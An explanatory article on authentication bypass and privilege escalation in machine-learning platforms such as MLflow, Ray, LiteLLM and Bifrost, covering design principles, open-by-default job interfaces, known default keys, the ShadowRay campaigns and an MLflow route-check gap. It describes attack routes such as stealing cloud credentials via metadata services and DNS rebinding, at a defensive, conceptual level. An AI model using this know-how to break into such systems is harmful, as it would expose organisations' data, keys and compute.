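# Privilege escalation and authentication bypass in AI platforms: how the failures happen, why they recur and what reduces them

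## What do authentication and authorization do in an AI platform?

An AI platform is a computer system that many people share to train, track, store, publish or serve machine-learning models. Because it is shared, it needs authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization, which decides whether that person or program may take the requested action. A flaw in authentication can let a stranger reach a protected function without proving a valid identity, which is called an authentication bypass. A flaw in authorization can let someone gain rights that nobody granted, which is called privilege escalation. Both problems also occur outside AI, but AI platforms differ in the value of what the checks protect, and most of them exist to run other people's programs.

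### What each kind of platform holds

An experiment tracker records each model training run's settings, measured results and resulting model files. MLflow, an open-source tracker, groups runs into experiments and keeps finished models in a registry. It can also store an organisation's API keys, the secret strings its programs use to access paid outside language models. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* lists permissions for those keys as well as for experiments and models. Someone who breaks into a tracker may therefore be able to steal API keys as well as training records.

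A compute cluster is a group of machines that share heavy computing work. Ray is an open-source framework for running clusters. Developers submit programs as jobs, and Ray spreads them over the machines. A cluster's main asset is computing power, but its machines also hold any data and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that current jobs have loaded.

A model hub is a site where users publish and download models and datasets, often with the option to run them. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, called Spaces. A login hardly matters for reading public models, but access control matters for the private models and data that companies also keep there. It matters for public models too, because users can trust a model only as far as they can trust the controls on who may change it.

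An LLM gateway is a server that holds an organisation's keys for several language-model providers and forwards requests to them. LiteLLM, a gateway that organisations run on their own machines, provides access to more than 100 providers through one address. Staff and applications don't need the real provider keys because each gets a virtual key with its own budget, rate limit and list of permitted models. This arrangement is good for accounting, but it concentrates the risk because the real keys are all stored in one place.

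In a managed cloud service, such as Amazon SageMaker AI or Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), the cloud company runs the machines and the customer sends data and code. What the service can access matters more than what it stores. A training job reads its data from the customer's general cloud storage, so the service needs permission to enter an account where the customer may keep many other things.

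### One request, from login to running job

Suppose a user with the viewer role tries to start a training job. A role is a named set of permissions. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* lists Owner, Editor and Viewer as the basic roles. Products handle such a request differently, but the steps come in much the same order.

The user logs in and receives a token, a string that a program presents to prove its identity or its rights. MLflow's built-in login doesn't use tokens, so the client program sends the username and password with each request. Tokens vary in what they allow. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes a read token that opens every repository its owner can read, a write token that adds the right to change things, and a fine-grained token that can cover a single model. A token can't exceed its owner's rights, so a write token does not let someone with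 only read access in an organisation make changes there. Some tokens don't represent a person. LiteLLM's *Role-based Access Controls (RBAC)* describes team keys that belong to no user and keep working after employees leave. Whatever its scope, a token normally works for anyone who has a copy.

The request to start the job now reaches the server with the token attached. Middleware, the code that handles every request before the requested function runs, checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and identifies its owner. In LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway looks for the virtual key in a cache (a fast temporary store) and checks the database only if the key is not there. It then checks the key's budget, followed by the rate limits for the server, the key, the user and the team, before passing the request on towards a provider. Some routes (the addresses of individual functions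 on a server) have to skip the token check because users need to reach the login page before they have logged in. Administrators can add other exceptions. LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* describes a setting that lists public routes and another that lists routes for administrators only.

The server uses a valid token to identify the user, then checks the user's role to decide whether to allow the request. In MLflow, each route has its own required permission. Creating a prompt optimization job (an automated search for better instructions to a model) requires the right to update the job's experiment. A user with only the READ permission lacks that right, so the server should reject the request with code 403, "Forbidden". A request without a valid login gets code 401 instead, which web standards label "Unauthorized" even though it reports an authentication failure.

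Deciding what a user may do can take several steps. In MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, a role is a list of grants, each of which specifies a resource type, one item or all items of that type, and a permission level. The server first allows access if the user is a platform administrator. It then does the same for users with a grant of full authority over the workspace, an isolated area for one team. For everyone else, an explicit denial overrides any positive grant on the same resource; if there is no denial, the highest grant applies. A default level, READ unless an administrator changes it, is the minimum. A user with permission to edit all experiments and a denial on experiment 42 can therefore edit every experiment except that one. If the same user also manages the workspace, the denial has no effect because the server allows access before checking for denials.

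Suppose the user is an editor and the server accepts the job. The program may run for days after the editor has gone home, and it needs to read training data and save weights. It therefore runs under a service identity, an account that belongs to software rather than a person. Cloud providers call this a service account, service agent or execution role. In Amazon SageMaker AI, the caller names the role in the request (AWS, *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*), while Google Cloud by default runs training code under an account that Google manages for the customer's project. On a cloud machine, the job typically gets this account's credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that supplies them to programs on the machine.

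A check can be missing or wrong at every stage of this path.

| Point in the path | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Nobody switched it on, or the password is public knowledge | A stranger walks in without defeating any check |
| Middleware: which routes | A route lies outside the middleware, or an exception covers it by mistake | Authentication bypass |
| Middleware: which tokens | The server accepts a forged, expired or unrelated token | Authentication bypass, sometimes under a name of the attacker's choosing |
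| Permission check: the role | The route has no role check, so any login will do | Escalation to a higher role |
| Permission check: the object | The server checks the role but not whose experiment or key it is | Escalation to another user's data |
| Service identity | The job's account has rights that its starter lacks | Escalation through the job |

### Bypass and the two directions of escalation

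An authentication bypass requires a protected function and a way round the protection. For example, in LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, the power to create new virtual keys on a gateway starts with the administrator's master key. If a faulty rule treated the key-creating route as public, anyone who could reach the server could issue themselves a key and run up bills with the organisation's providers. A cluster with no login has an equally serious problem, but strictly speaking it isn't an authentication bypass, because there is no authentication to bypass.

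Privilege escalation usually starts from a valid account and can be vertical or horizontal. In vertical escalation, a user gains a higher role. MLflow lets only administrators make another user an administrator; without that check, any user could promote themselves. In horizontal escalation, a user gains the data or rights of another user at the same level. MLflow guards against this by letting ordinary users read only their own account records.

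A horizontal flaw can also lead to vertical escalation. On MLflow, only administrators and the account's own user may change its password. If that check is missing, one user can change another's password, which looks like a horizontal flaw, but a user who changes the administrator's password can then log in as the administrator. Read-only roles also make it harder to rank roles by privilege. A "proxy admin viewer" on LiteLLM can see all keys and all spending but cannot create a key, whereas an ordinary internal user can create keys, if the team allows it, but sees only their own. Neither role has all of the other's permissions, so a check that ranks roles on a single scale would get one of them wrong.

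Security documents often call privilege escalation "elevation of privilege". It is one of the six threats in STRIDE, a standard checklist that *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies to the whole life of a machine-learning system.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for a recorded software vulnerability, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a number. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker needs an account first and how much they could read or alter. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists only flaws that attackers have used.

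### Why permission to start a job is different

A compute cluster is built to run its users' programs. On an ordinary website, a visitor who manages to run their own program on the server has broken in. Engineers call this remote code execution and treat it as close to the worst thing that can happen. Ray's *Security*, a page of the project's documentation, states that anyone who can reach the dashboard, the job service or the remote client of a cluster can run any code they like on it. It adds that Ray makes no distinction between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit hides an intruder's control of a machine; S3 is Amazon's storage service.) Ray works this way by design, since a framework that runs arbitrary research code has no way to identify code its owner would disapprove of.

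Ray moves objects between machines in a variant of pickle, a Python format in which loading an object can run code. Allowing a user to send such an object therefore, in practice, allows them to run a program.

Someone who gets past the check on starting jobs can therefore use the machine, open any data the job's account can open and, unless something else prevents it, reach the other work on the same machines. Nothing inside a Ray cluster prevents it. Ray can schedule many jobs side by side but does not try to isolate them, and it has no access controls between developers who share a cluster, so teams that need separation have to run separate clusters. Version 2.52.0 added a token login, which helps keep outsiders out but does not separate jobs or developers inside the cluster.

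The other platforms share this trait to different degrees. Managed cloud services run the customer's training code, and Hugging Face runs Spaces written by its users. MLflow mostly keeps records, though it now also has routes for starting jobs. The LLM gateway is the exception, since its main purpose is to forward text, but an intruder there can use the keys, which can be costly. On the other platforms, role names borrowed from office software can mislead, because an editor who can start jobs can do more than damage documents. That editor can run any program with the rights of the service identity.

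### Three principles from 1975

Shared computers had these problems long before machine learning did. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for machines whose users should not all have the same authority. They noted that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. They also explained that testing is a poor guide to security because a secure system must prevent every unauthorized use. Proving that it does would require anticipating every threat, and ordinary use seldom reveals an unwanted way in. Their lowest class of system, "unprotected", could not stop a determined user from reaching every piece of information in the machine. The inside of a Ray cluster is unprotected in this sense by design. Three of the eight principles bear directly on AI platforms.

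Complete mediation means checking authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the stored result has to change whenever the user's authority does. Any gateway that caches keys, as LiteLLM does, therefore has to remove the cached copy when an administrator cancels a key.

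The principle also applies when users can reach the same object in several ways. MLflow can restrict access to the runs inside experiments, but its server rejects any rule about one particular run. The developers reasoned that such a rule might be enforced when a user opens the run directly but not when the run appears in a search, and they judged this partial enforcement to be worse than having no rule.

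The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". This is now called deny by default, and it means refusing every request that no rule explicitly allows. It makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule that grants access tends to shut out someone who should get in, who then complains, while a faulty rule that excludes people tends to let someone in without anyone complaining. A related principle is failing closed, which means refusing access when a check meets an error or an unforeseen case, such as a database that does not answer. A system that grants access in that situation fails open.

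Since version 3.17, an MLflow administrator can deny access to one model within a broader grant. Some of these denials refer to the model by name, so renaming the model could have lifted the denial without anyone noticing. The developers therefore made the server reject such renames, even from administrators, until someone removes the rules in question. MLflow also departs outright from the 1975 advice, because on a standard installation a user whom no rule mentions can read everything. This is a sensible convenience for a small team that shares its results, and an administrator can switch it off. With separate workspaces turned on, the usual default is to refuse access.

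Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights that its task needs. A job that reads one dataset and writes one model should have access only to those two places. The principle limits the damage from mistakes, though it does not prevent them, and it leaves fewer programs to inspect when something has gone wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and they offered their principles as warnings rather than laws, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look.

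### The confused deputy

Sometimes every check works as intended and the outcome is still wrong. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls it a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. The company had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write files there so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

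It is hard to say who made the mistake. The compiler could have blocked all writes outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have blocked writes to that one file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever a colleague added another. Hardy's answer is that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. "Confused deputy" has since become the general name for a program with high rights that someone without those rights can misuse.

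Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that identify an object and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose operating system relied on capabilities throughout, so he was also arguing for a product, but his diagnosis holds whether or not one accepts capabilities as the solution.

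On an AI platform, a user names a dataset in a request, and the platform, or a job running under its service identity, opens the dataset with its own rights. Unless a developer has added a check that the user may read that dataset, the storage system checks only the rights of the trusted service. Fine-grained tokens help only partly. Holding one confers a right, as holding a capability does, but the request still names the dataset separately, as text, and the program that opens it may use different rights.

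## Why do some AI platforms start with no login or a known password?

The checks described so far only help if someone has switched them on. Developers first try many AI platforms on their laptops, where a login protects very little and slows them down, so some makers ship their software with the login off or with a publicly known password. This becomes a problem when an operator moves the software to a shared server and keeps those settings. Ray, a framework for compute clusters, is the best-documented case, partly because its makers openly argued that the missing login was not a flaw.

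### A job interface open to anyone

On August 28, 2023, the security-testing firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported three vulnerabilities in Ray to Anyscale, the company that develops it. The most serious was that Ray's dashboard and remote client accepted jobs without a login from anyone who could reach them over the network. The other two let a caller read any file that the dashboard's account could read and make the dashboard fetch any web address. Anyscale fixed those two in version 2.8.1 but did not add a login. The missing login is now listed as CVE-2023-48022.

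In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, Ray's machines had full rights over the customer's virtual machines and storage by default. Bishop Fox's testers made the dashboard fetch those machines' credentials from the metadata service, then used them to take control of an existing machine in the same cloud account. Anyone able to submit a job could use it to try to get the same credentials, so fixing the dashboard blocked only one way of getting them.

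Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, had sent huntr, a site where the security company Protect AI collected reports of flaws, two reports about the open interface. Both were closed because Anyscale maintained that Ray worked this way by design. Protect AI published a ready-made attack module that used the open job interface, but it did not list the missing login as a vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, still shows the disagreement. Its severity ratings work out at 9.8 out of 10, but it is marked "disputed", with a note that Anyscale considers the report irrelevant because Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks.

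### Anyscale's argument

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company called the reported problems bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Ray's core purpose, according to Anyscale, is to provide "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service". One of the bugs let a caller run code by sending the dashboard a malformed address. But anyone who could send that request could also run the same code by submitting an ordinary job, which the dashboard is designed to allow, so the bug gave them no new privileges.

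If everyone who can reach a cluster may run programs on it, the operator has to keep untrusted people from reaching it, using a private network, a firewall or a separate login server in front. On this view, the lack of a login inside Ray is not a flaw, because access is meant to be controlled outside the cluster.

Anyscale's staff also thought a login could do harm. They had considered adding one but held back for fear of "providing the facade of security". An operator who sees a password prompt may decide the firewall is no longer needed. Even with a login, Ray would not separate one job from another, and a single stolen password would open the whole cluster.

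This is a strong argument. Nobody reports it as a flaw when someone logged in to a computer can run programs on it. This approach also gives the security work to people who are often better placed to do it. Red Hat has built this kind of boundary into version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, a platform companies use to run Ray. The platform itself enforces network isolation, authentication and access control, so developers don't have to design these protections.

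Anyscale nevertheless accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release, as a second layer behind the network boundary. By then, the company had fixed four of the five problems researchers reported, leaving only the missing login.

### ShadowRay and the critics' reply

The argument depends on operators building the outer boundary, and many did not. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported a campaign it called ShadowRay. Since at least September 2023, attackers had been submitting jobs to Ray clusters that were open to the internet. They used the victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency and collected passwords and API keys from the machines. In November 2025 Oligo described a further campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which the attackers spread through a cluster with Ray's own scheduling and used captured clusters to attack others.

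Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in reporting them. But the attackers it described did what Ray's developers say anyone with access can do, and OSV's record of the missing login links to accounts of ShadowRay.

After Bishop Fox published its findings, Anyscale added warnings to Ray's documentation about exposing a cluster without other protection. Attackers were still finding open clusters two years later. Anyscale could fairly say that the victims had ignored plain instructions, but the warnings did not reach enough of the people running Ray, whereas a default setting reaches all of them.

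Bishop Fox had another objection that would apply even if every operator had a perfect firewall. A firewall controls which machines can connect, but it can't distinguish a colleague who wants to watch a job's progress from one who wants to start a job, because both need to reach the same dashboard. Ray's documentation had included an optional mode in which programs identify themselves with certificates, but Ray had no permissions to attach to those identities, so an administrator could not give anyone read-only access.

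An operator could put a proxy server in front of the dashboard to inspect each request and give some people read-only access, but the operator would then have to work out which of the dashboard's functions are harmless. Ray's developers recommend separate clusters, which work for two teams that distrust each other. They don't help when a manager should be able to see a cluster's results but not start jobs on it.

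### An optional login and a rejected CVE

Anyscale introduced token-based authentication for Ray in November 2025, as it had promised. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) described the login as filling in a "missing layer". It said that relying on the network had been sufficient for trusted environments but was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments", which is close to what the critics had been saying.

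The login in Ray 2.52.0 uses one secret token for the whole cluster. The operator puts a copy on every machine and gives one to every program that connects to the cluster. Ray then compares the token on each incoming request with the one the cluster started with. Some of the design is careful. Ray's *Token Authentication* explains that if the operator names a token file that Ray cannot read, Ray stops instead of quietly looking for a token elsewhere.

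However, the token never expires, Ray stores it as plain text by default, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. It addresses the complaint about strangers but not the one about roles, because everyone shares the same token and so has the same rights. Operators who run Ray on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines, can also use Kubernetes' own roles to decide which users may enter a cluster.

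The new login was also off until the operator turned it on. Saglam's announcement confusingly called it "opt-out", which normally means on until someone turns it off.

On November 26, 2025, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and can issue CVE numbers, published CVE-2025-34351 about this default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gives it a severity of 9.3 and credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh. The complaint was narrower than Bishop Fox's because Ray now had a login, and VulnCheck objected that operators had to turn it on themselves. VulnCheck also noted that Anyscale planned to turn the login on by default in a later release.

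VulnCheck marked the CVE number as rejected after six days, on December 2, at the request of MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the number was rejected because VulnCheck had not identified a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". A later revision added that the number conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

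The CVE programme rejected the report for two reasons. It judged Ray's default by Anyscale's published security model, which requires clusters to sit inside a controlled network, and it did not want two numbers for what it saw as overlapping problems. But if leaving the login off is not a vulnerability, it is odd to reject the report for overlapping with an older vulnerability record that the programme still publishes and that is still disputed. The rejection did not settle whether the default was wise, and it changed nothing on any cluster.

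Not all other databases followed the rejection. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, publishes its own warnings about flaws. OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) reproduces GitHub's warning about this case, which was still rated critical in a revision dated February 2026, two months after the rejection.

Companies can miss this risk if they rely on lists of affected versions. OSV's record of CVE-2023-48022 names only Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, and GitHub's warning covers every version up to 2.52.0, but Ray's login remained off by default for several releases after 2.52.0. A company that checked version 2.55 against these two lists would therefore find nothing wrong, even if its cluster accepted jobs from anyone on the internet.

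### An attack from inside the boundary

Also in November 2025, researchers disclosed CVE-2025-62593, which tests Anyscale's argument in a different way. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes an attack that reaches Ray through a developer's browser. The developer has Ray running on their own machine and visits a malicious website, or a harmless one that carries a malicious advertisement. The page then makes the browser send a request to Ray, so the intruder never connects to Ray directly.

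Browsers normally restrict what a page from one site can do with another. The attackers get around this with DNS rebinding. They change the network address behind the page's domain name so that the browser treats the local Ray service as the site the page came from. The browser can reach Ray because it runs on the developer's machine, and it becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, when the attackers use that access. The same attack works against Ray clusters on other machines that the developer's computer can reach.

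Ray's developers had foreseen part of this. Older versions tried to block browsers by rejecting any request whose User-Agent header, the line in which a program identifies itself, began with "Mozilla". Attackers could bypass this check in Firefox and Safari. The rule also violated the principle of fail-safe defaults, because it blocked specific callers and admitted everyone else.

Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. In August 2026, nine months after the disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that attackers were exploiting it and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

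Anyscale's 2023 reasoning doesn't excuse this flaw. It let the stranger behind the web page submit jobs without permission, which makes it a vulnerability even under Anyscale's own definition. A firewall at the edge of the network doesn't help much, since the harmful request starts inside. A required token would have helped, because the malicious page has no token to send. This is the best argument for a login inside Ray, and it applies even to developers who followed all the network advice.

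### Is Ray's login on by default now?

Whether Ray starts without a login depends on the version and on how the operator starts the cluster. Ray's developers are changing the default in two steps, beginning with local clusters.

| Ray version | A script starts its own local cluster | An operator starts the main machine by hand | The cluster spans several machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | No token login exists | No token login exists | No token login exists |
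| 2.52.0 to 2.58 | Off unless switched on | Off unless switched on | Off unless switched on |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On; Ray creates a token if there is none | On only if a token already exists | Not yet on by default throughout |
| 2.61 onwards | On; Ray creates a token if there is none | On; Ray refuses to start without a token | On |

In November 2026 the developers were still telling operators to distribute tokens before upgrading to version 2.61. The large shared clusters targeted in the ShadowRay attacks are the last to get the safer default.

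If an operator starts the main machine by hand and has never made a token, Ray 2.59 fails open. It logs a warning, which is easy to miss, and starts the cluster with no login. In the same situation, Ray 2.61 fails closed and stops before starting anything. A machine or program whose login setting differs from the cluster's gets an error, and Ray never falls back to running without a login. Operators can still run an open cluster, but they have to explicitly disable the login on every machine and connecting program.

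The pace is slow because every machine and program that uses a cluster needs the same token, so an abrupt change would break working systems. In version 2.59, for example, a worker machine ignores any token it holds unless the operator has switched the login on there too, so it can't join a main machine that has the login on. That would disrupt a company halfway through a week of training, but the delay does more harm to a company with an open cluster.

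Even with login enabled everywhere, Ray's developers still tell operators to keep clusters in a controlled network, and in the manual they now warn against a false sense of security. For local use, they assume that the machine has only one user or that its owner trusts everyone who uses it.

### Passwords that everyone knows

Any platform with a login needs an administrator account at installation, before anyone has chosen a password. Newer versions of Ray either generate a secret or do not start until the operator supplies one. MLflow, the experiment tracker, shipped with a default password.

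Anyone could read that password in a configuration file, because MLflow is open source. An operator who turned on the built-in login without changing the password had a login page and a list of users, but anyone could log in as the administrator. This is the false confidence Anyscale's staff had worried about. An operator with no login at all might at least notice that the server requires no password.

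Peter Girnus of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend, reported the default password to MLflow in October 2025. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), published in February under the number CVE-2026-2635, warns that an attacker could run code with the administrator's rights. "Bypass" is a slightly loose term here, because the attacker passes the login check with a valid password that should never have been public.

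NVD's *CVE-2026-2635 Detail* (2026) lists two classifications of the flaw. Red Hat classed it as hard-coded credentials, meaning a secret written into the software, while the Zero Day Initiative classed it as a default password. The second label is more useful to an operator because it points to the remedy, which was to choose a new administrator password before letting anyone else reach the server. MLflow has issued an update, and the Zero Day Initiative refers readers to the project's code for what changed. Anyone who set up a server with the published password should still change it on the administrator's account rather than rely on an upgrade to do so.

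The LiteLLM gateway has a similar problem with its master key, which gives full administrative rights. The project's instructions use "sk-1234" as an example key, and some operators copied it into working systems. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that when Wiz, a cloud security company, scanned gateways open to the internet, nearly one in ten either accepted that key or required no authentication.

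Leaving the key out was no safer than keeping the example key, because LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator when no authentication was configured. This is reasonable on a laptop, where the only caller is probably the owner, but on a server it gives unidentified callers the highest role. Administrators could also submit Python code for the gateway to run as a custom filter on requests, and a flaw in that feature (CVE-2026-59821) let such code take over the machine with full system rights. In principle, an attacker needed an administrator's login first, but anyone who could reach a gateway with the example key or no key already had administrator access.

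LiteLLM fixed the automatic administrator rights alongside the code-running flaw, but the automatic rights never received their own CVE number, so a company that searches for flaws by number could overlook them. The fix by itself also doesn't protect a gateway whose master key is "sk-1234", because a caller who knows that key can still log in. The operator has to replace it with a long random key. If the gateway was open to the internet, it is prudent to replace the provider keys stored on it too, since a visitor may already have used the gateway to get them.

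Upgrading LiteLLM does not remove one other risk. An administrator can make it forward requests to any address, and Wiz's researchers used this feature to obtain the gateway's cloud credentials. LiteLLM does not consider this a vulnerability and has not changed it. Its reasoning is similar to Anyscale's, that an administrator is supposed to have wide powers. As a result, anyone who obtains the master key can also obtain the cloud credentials.

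### When a safe default moves to a server

Bifrost, an open-source gateway to more than 20 model providers, has a default that can be tolerable in one setup and dangerous in another. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) reports that the login on its management interface is off by default. The ordinary Bifrost program accepts management requests only from the machine it runs on, which limits the harm. The official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, listens on all network addresses. Once the operator opens the relevant port, other machines can use the management interface without logging in.

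Bifrost supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside programs and data. Some MCP tools are programs that the gateway starts itself, so registering one means telling the gateway which command to run. Bifrost ran the command immediately, before checking that it started a working tool. With the login off, a stranger could run a command of their choice with one request and reach the provider keys stored on the gateway. Yuval Moravchick of the security company JFrog found the flaw, which was assigned CVE-2026-90898 and a severity score of 9.8.

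An operator could stay safe by turning on the management login, choosing strong credentials and keeping the interface off untrusted networks. Version 2.1.0 of Bifrost stops callers who have not logged in from registering a tool of this kind. That protects the most dangerous function, but is a narrower change than turning the login on for everyone. JFrog also advises operators who ran an exposed gateway without a login to treat it as compromised and replace all its keys.

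Repairing one function at a time had already failed once. JFrog's Or Peles had found that a stranger could make some builds of Bifrost download and run a plug-in from any web address. Version 2.0.0 fixed that but still had the flaw in tool registration. Both flaws were dangerous because the management interface came with its login off. As long as that remains the default, developers have to remember to protect each new management function against strangers.

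Cloudflare, which hosts an AI gateway, changed its default in November 2026. According to *Cloudflare AI Gateway Makes Authentication One-Way* (2026), new gateways require authentication, and customers who have it on cannot turn it off through the dashboard or the API. A hosted service has less reason than Ray or Bifrost to start open, because it never runs on just one developer's laptop. The restriction also guards against the common mistake of disabling the login for a quick test and forgetting to restore it.

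## How can part of an API stay open after login is switched on?

An operator can turn on the login, choose a strong password and still leave part of the server open. An API (application programming interface) is the set of routes through which other programs use a server, and a login protects only the routes where the server checks it. According to MLflow's documentation, when the login is on, "users must authenticate before accessing any resources on the Tracking Server". In version 3.9.0, the experiment routes did require a password, but anyone who could reach the server could use its job and trace routes without one (CVE-2026-2652).

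### Two web frameworks in one server

A web framework is a software library that takes in requests and passes each one to the function that answers it. MLflow's server uses two, Flask and FastAPI, because its developers have been gradually moving routes from Flask to FastAPI. *CVE-2026-2652* (2026), an analysis by the security company Safe Security, traces the flaw to this move. The developers had updated only part of the login code to match.

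MLflow's Flask routes have their own login check. Requests for its FastAPI routes never pass through Flask, so MLflow's developers wrote middleware to check them separately. The middleware runs on every request and calls a function to look up the check for the requested path. The function returned a check, which the middleware then ran, only for paths that began with "/gateway/", the prefix for MLflow's own LLM gateway. For every other path the function returned nothing, and the middleware let the request through.

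That was correct for Flask routes, because Flask would check the login later. But FastAPI also served the routes for jobs, traces and MLflow's built-in assistant, and those routes had no later check. An empty result could mean either that Flask would check the request or that nobody had written a check for it, and the middleware always treated it as the first case.

| Routes in MLflow 3.9.0 | Framework | Login check that runs | What an anonymous caller gets |
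|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Flask | Flask's own | A refusal (code 401) |
| LLM gateway | FastAPI | The middleware's | A refusal |
| Jobs | FastAPI | None | An answer, including other people's results |
| Trace ingestion | FastAPI | None | The server processes the trace |
| Built-in assistant | FastAPI | None | The request goes through |

The middleware failed open, letting through requests that had no check. Refusing all of them would have blocked the Flask routes as well, so the developers first needed a way to distinguish routes that Flask protects from unprotected routes.

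An operator was unlikely to notice the gap. The obvious way to test a login is to send a request without a password, and the server would have refused such a request for a list of experiments. Safe Security's testers tried both a Flask route and a job route without a password on version 3.9.0 with the login on. The server refused the request to the Flask route but answered the one to the job route.

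The flaw affected servers that used MLflow's built-in login and ran under uvicorn, a program that serves FastAPI applications and is the default in MLflow 3. The managed versions from Databricks and Microsoft Azure were not affected because they have separate login systems. A proxy server with its own login would also have protected these servers, because it checks each request before either framework receives it.

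### What a stranger could do

OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.6 out of 10. A caller with no account could submit jobs, read their results, cancel running ones and insert traces into experiments.

Anyone allowed to submit a job to a Ray cluster can run any program on it. MLflow is stricter. *MLflow CVE-2026-0545* (2026), an analysis by ZeroPath, another security company, explains that an administrator has to turn on job execution and that a job can call only functions on an approved list. The published demonstration of the flaw ran operating-system commands, but on a test server where the tester had approved a function that ran any command it received. Few sensible administrators would approve such a function. Even where the approved functions were harmless, a stranger could still read confidential results, flood the server with work or stop other people's jobs.

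A stranger might also have been able to spend the organisation's money. According to ZeroPath's *MLflow CVE-2026-2652* (2026), submitted jobs could call scorers (programs that grade an AI application's output) using the provider keys stored on the server. ZeroPath labels that page as AI-generated and warns that it may contain errors, so the claim needs to be confirmed by testing.

The trace routes were open even with job execution turned off, so they exposed more servers. A trace is a step-by-step record of what an AI application did, such as each call it made to a model. Safe Security's testers sent a malformed trace without logging in, and the server returned an error about the format instead of requiring a login.

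Safe Security warns that false traces could lead a company to release a bad model if it promotes models automatically based on experiment metrics. The attack would work only if the company's system used traces to make that decision, and the testers did not demonstrate it. A more ordinary risk is that a team investigating a fault in its application would be reading records of events that never happened.

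### What version 3.10.0 changed

MLflow's *CHANGELOG* (2026) lists the fix under version 3.10.0 as "Add missing authentication for fastapi routes". The entry is one line in a long list of bug fixes and carries no security warning, so an operator skimming the list to decide whether to upgrade could easily have missed it.

According to Safe Security, the developers extended the lookup function so that it returns a check for the job, trace and assistant routes. They also wrote tests to confirm that the job and trace routes refuse requests sent without a login, according to ZeroPath's AI-generated analysis.

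This closes the known gap. According to Safe Security's description, though, the developers added the missing entries but kept a design that requires paths to be listed. If an unlisted path still gets no check, the next group of FastAPI routes will be open until someone adds it to the function.

### One flaw with two CVE numbers

CVE-2026-0545 concerns the same job routes, and some databases still list it as unfixed. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the record from huntr, a site for reporting flaws. Huntr listed every version up to "latest" as affected and named no fix. Snyk's database entry, *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting mlflow package* (2026), therefore states that no fixed version exists. Someone running MLflow 3.10.0 could conclude that strangers can still submit jobs to their server.

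CVE-2026-0545 and CVE-2026-2652 almost certainly describe the same flaw. ZeroPath traced CVE-2026-0545 to the same lookup function and the same versions, 3.9.0 and earlier, as CVE-2026-2652. The duplicate seems to have arisen because two people reported the problem to huntr separately. Snyk credits CVE-2026-0545 to a researcher called raltheo, while Snyk's *Authentication Bypass by Primary Weakness Affecting mlflow package* (2026) credits CVE-2026-2652 to one called alrightryanx. The report for CVE-2026-2652 covered traces as well as jobs, and its GCVE record names the MLflow code change that fixed the flaw.

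The evidence also counts against an incomplete fix. The developers would have to have tried and failed to protect the job routes in some release, but huntr had reserved both numbers before version 3.10.0 came out.

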